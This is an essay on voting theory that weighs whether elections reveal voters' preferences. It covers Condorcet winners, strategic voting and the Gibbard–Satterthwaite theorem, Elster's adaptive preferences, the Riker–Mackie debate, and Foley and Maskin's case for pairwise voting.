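The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives an example much like the 100-voter election in *Democracy Defended*. Forty voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins with 40 votes, although the other 60 voters like A least. Those 60 can prevent this by uniting behind C, who then wins 60 to 40. That would look like a landslide, yet voters prefer B to C by 65 to 35. A clear majority is normally the best evidence a plurality count can provide of what voters want, but here it is misleading.

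The Condorcet winner is defined by voters' preferences, so B is the Condorcet winner in Mackie's example however people vote. Misleading ballots are therefore a fault of plurality elections and don't undermine the concept of a Condorcet winner.

Anyone who calls the winner of a plurality election the Condorcet winner needs evidence from outside the count, unless only two candidates ran. That evidence is strong for Trump against Harris and much weaker for Haley against Trump. Barbaro and Steiner used polls to estimate voters' rankings in German districts, and their estimates disagreed with the count in about one district in nine.

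### Why every voting rule affects its own ballots

Better ballots would help, but by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences when at least three candidates can win.

Any voting rule that always elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first, when there is one, sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting her preferences. A majority cycle with three voters shows why. One voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. If the rule elects A, the B, C, A voter gets her last choice. By moving C to the top of her ballot, she gives C first place on two of the three ballots, so C wins, and she prefers C to A. If the rule elects B, the C, A, B voter can do the same for A, and if it elects C, the A, B, C voter can do the same for B.

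Miller notes that pairwise voting, which elects the Condorcet winner, is strategyproof as long as it produces a winner. But voters can vote strategically so that no candidate beats all the others.

Foley and Maskin show how insincere ballots could have produced a cycle in Alaska's August 2022 special election, in which Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner. In their rounded figures, he beats Mary Peltola by 46% to 43% and Sarah Palin by 53.5% to 33.5%. About a quarter of the voters ranked Peltola first, Begich second and Palin last. If nearly half of them, 12% of the electorate, had falsely ranked Palin second and Begich last, Palin would have beaten Begich by 45.5% to 41.5%. Begich would still have beaten Peltola, and Peltola would still have beaten Palin by 49% to 45%, so there would have been no Condorcet winner.

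When each candidate loses to another, a second rule has to pick the winner. Foley and Maskin calculate that Peltola would win if that rule were Borda's point count, so the rule would reward her supporters for misreporting their preferences. She would also win under the rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest, because she loses to Begich by 3 points, while Begich loses to Palin and Palin loses to Peltola by 4 points each.

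Maskin and a colleague, Robinette, have designed a rule that resists this manoeuvre. If there is no Condorcet winner, it drops the candidate with the least varied support. The rule measures variety by counting the different rankings that put a candidate first, ignoring any that fewer than 4% of voters submitted. After the false ballots, Peltola and Begich each have three such rankings and Palin has two, so the rule drops Palin. Begich then beats Peltola by the same 46% to 43% as before, so the false ballots don't change the result. Voters who like a centrist best may put either side second, so centrists tend to have the most varied support.

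This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem allows voters to rank candidates in any order, while the new rule is resistant only when most voters rank them along a left-right line. Foley and Maskin set the 4% threshold using results from Alaska and Maine. They also say that nobody knows how serious strategic voting would be under pairwise voting.

Ballots under a Condorcet method would therefore also depend partly on the voting rule, though probably less than plurality ballots do. To vote strategically under plurality rule, a person only has to believe that her favourite cannot win. The Alaskan strategy required tens of thousands of Peltola's supporters to rank the candidate they liked least above one they could accept.

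### Preferences that adapt to the choices on offer

Suppose that some Centre supporters come to prefer Left after years of watching Centre lose. We would naturally call them Left supporters now. Outside influences such as parents, newspapers and campaign speeches shape all preferences, so if outside influence disqualified a preference, no preference would count.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social theorist, argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that preferences are suspect when people form them, without noticing, in response to what is out of reach. He called these preferences adaptive. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster saw adaptive preferences as a problem for social choice theory, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences, since people may be satisfied only because they have already given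 up on the alternative.

Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by asking what would happen if the option became available again. Someone who moved from the city to the country and learned that she disliked city life would stay in the country even if she could move back. The fox presumably would want the grapes again if they hung lower. A Centre supporter who had moved to Left but returned to Centre as soon as it had a chance of winning would have adapted her preference, while one who stayed with Left would have changed her mind. By this test, an influenced preference is still a preference, but it may be a poor guide to what the person would choose from a longer list.

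Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised a similar problem about poverty. People who have been badly off for a long time may learn to want little and say they are content, so their contentment is a bad measure of how well they live. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as being well fed or taking part in the life of their community. This works for poverty because hunger is bad for people whether or not they complain. There is no comparable measure of whether a voter ought to prefer Left or Centre, so Elster's test is more useful in elections. Sen does not oppose pairwise voting, and in 2016 he and Maskin wrote a newspaper article entitled "How Majority Rule Might Have Stopped Donald Trump".

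So far the evidence that elections change preferences in this way is thin. The shifts in the cognitive-dissonance experiment were small, and there was little sign that French voters had come to think better of candidates who finished first. Plurality rule may create the preferences it then records, but nobody has shown that it does so on a scale that would change a Condorcet winner.

A related claim, that elections influence which politicians voters have any opinion about, is easier to defend. A third of Gallup's sample had no opinion of Haley in January 2024, in the middle of her campaign for president. These people had no ranking of Haley, Trump and Harris for a better survey to uncover, though they might have formed one if she had been on the November ballot. The reply that a bad measurement leaves the concept intact therefore does not help here.

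### Riker's attack on the popular will

William Riker (1920–1993), an American political scientist at the University of Rochester, made the most sweeping argument of this kind. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that voting could not reveal a will of the people. He was attacking what he called populism, which the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* describes as the beliefs that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law.

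Riker argued, in part, that the result depends on the voting rule as well as the voters. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, quotes his remark that Zeus, even if he knew every voter's true tastes, could not predict the result without knowing the method of counting. In one of Riker's examples, scientists ranked possible spacecraft flight paths. Two methods of counting their rankings picked one set of paths, two others picked another, and plurality rule would have picked a third.

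Riker also relied on Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. One of these is that the group's choice between two options must not depend on what people think of a third. From this proof and the possibility of cycles, Riker argued that whoever controls the agenda may control the result, and that observers cannot identify the elections in which this happens. He wrote that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones" (reproduced by Econlib). He concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty", a line that opens *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013). In Riker's view, elections can only let voters remove officials.

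Romania's 2009 presidential election seems to support him. Traian Basescu beat Mircea Geoana in the run-off by 50.33% to 49.66%, so he was the Condorcet winner of that pair. But Warren D. Smith, whose analysis Kurrild-Klitgaard reports, concluded from campaign polls that Basescu would have lost to either of two candidates eliminated in the first round. Geoana would have beaten both, which makes a cycle. If about one run-off voter in 300 had switched from Basescu to Geoana, there would have been no cycle, and Geoana would have been the Condorcet winner among all four.

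Mackie wrote *Democracy Defended* against Riker's argument. He had been a forestry workers' organiser and a lobbyist before graduate school, and the theories he studied there did not match the politics he had known. He recalls an acquaintance who knew a great deal about China telling him that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship because Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary, and Mackie could not yet explain why that was wrong.

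Mackie's reply, summarised in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), is mostly empirical. Many theorists had estimated the risk of cycles by assuming that every possible ranking was equally common, which makes cycles as likely as they can be. Any departure from this assumption makes cycles rarer as the electorate grows, and real voters' preferences contain hardly any. Common voting rules disagree in examples built for the purpose but tend to agree on real preferences. Strategic voting generally pushes results towards the centre. One election might hide a manipulation, but it does not follow that all of them could, so observers can know voters' preferences approximately.

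The evidence supports Mackie's claim that cycles are rare. Besides the surveys and ballots already described, Foley and Maskin cite 185 American ranked-ballot elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices, and all but two had a Condorcet winner. So did all but one of 155 such elections in New South Wales. Mackie's claim that voting rules agree has less support. In the survey data from 253 elections, the Condorcet winner came first in only about two thirds of the plurality elections. That is a small sample of national results, so it is weak evidence against him, but it suggests that the choice of rule matters fairly often.

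Mackie is least convincing on the agenda. He thinks unequal control over the options is a limited problem that equal access to the agenda would solve. But donors, party leaders and primary voters have far more influence than other people over which two candidates reach the final contest, even when voters' preferences contain no cycle. Limiting the field affects which candidate a majority can choose, so Riker's warning about agendas holds even if cycles are rare.

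Election results still carry some information about what voters want. If Left beats Right by 53 to 47 in a sincere two-candidate vote, most voters prefer Left to Right, though they may not have wanted Left above all. The result also keeps Right, the Condorcet loser, out of office. Riker's alternative needs results to carry some information too. Mackie describes it as the random removal of officials, and if results mean nothing, it is hard to see how removal could be anything but random.

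### The case for recording more comparisons

To collect more information from voters, Foley and Maskin propose an open primary that sends three candidates to the general election, where voters choose between each pair. They argue that this respects majority opinion and favours compromise. It also stops a candidate who cannot win from changing the result between the two who can.

Foley and Maskin use the example of the 2022 Senate election in Ohio, where Rob Portman, a traditional Republican, retired. He would probably have lost the primary to the Trump-backed candidate, who turned out to be JD Vance. They guess that in a three-way race, 46% of voters would have ranked Vance first, 38% the Democrat Tim Ryan and 16% Portman. Portman would therefore have come last under plurality rule, but he would have beaten Vance by 54% to 46% and Ryan by 60% to 40% in head-to-head races.

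The legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos found that pairwise voting would have elected almost all the same people in hundreds of ranked-ballot elections. Foley and Maskin reply that his data leave out people like Portman, who did not run because they expected to lose. This is a strong reply, but it means much of the benefit they expect comes from contests that never took place, whose vote shares have to be guessed.

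Some critics fear that pairwise voting would elect little-known compromise candidates. A Condorcet winner may be nobody's first choice, and voters may rank a stranger second because they have heard nothing bad about her. Portman, however, was well known as a sitting senator, and any candidate who reached the final three would face a general election campaign. Candidates would also need a fair number of first choices to get through the primary, which would keep out unknown candidates, along with any Condorcet winner whose support consists mostly of second choices.

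Another objection is that pairwise comparisons ignore how strongly people feel. Mackie gives the example of an electorate in which 51 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 14 rank them C, B, A. A has an outright majority and is the Condorcet winner, although 49 voters rank A last and every voter ranks B first or second. Borda's method gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins by 135 points to 102. Foley and Maskin count sensitivity to strength of feeling in favour of Borda's method, but they prefer pairwise voting because Borda's method is easier to manipulate.

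Rankings also measure the strength of preferences only crudely, since a second choice may be nearly as good as the first or barely tolerable. The example is a fair reason not to treat the Condorcet winner as the only possible meaning of "what the voters want". It doesn't justify keeping plurality rule, however, because plurality ballots record even less about the strength of preferences, and plurality rule also elects A with these 100 voters.

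The best defence of the present system is that a choice between two candidates is simple and gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences. Miller observes that a third candidate can change the winner under any voting rule, and mentions this as an argument for a two-party system. Pairwise voting also becomes tedious as the number of candidates grows.

Foley's "bracket voting" is meant to keep voting simple by having voters choose between only two candidates in each contest. Four candidates compete in two semifinals, and the winners meet in a final some weeks later. If one of the four is the Condorcet winner, she wins both of her contests whatever the draw, provided that the same people vote in both rounds and vote for the candidate they prefer. But some may vote strategically in a semifinal, supporting the weaker candidate to give their favourite an easier final.

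Two-candidate elections avoid that problem only on election day. The strategy comes earlier, when politicians decide whether to run, donors decide whom to fund, and primary voters weigh whom they like against who can win. In Texas in 2026, people choosing between Ken Paxton and James Talarico had no reason to vote for the one they liked less. But only Republican primary voters could choose between Paxton and John Cornyn, and nobody could vote in a contest between Cornyn and Talarico.
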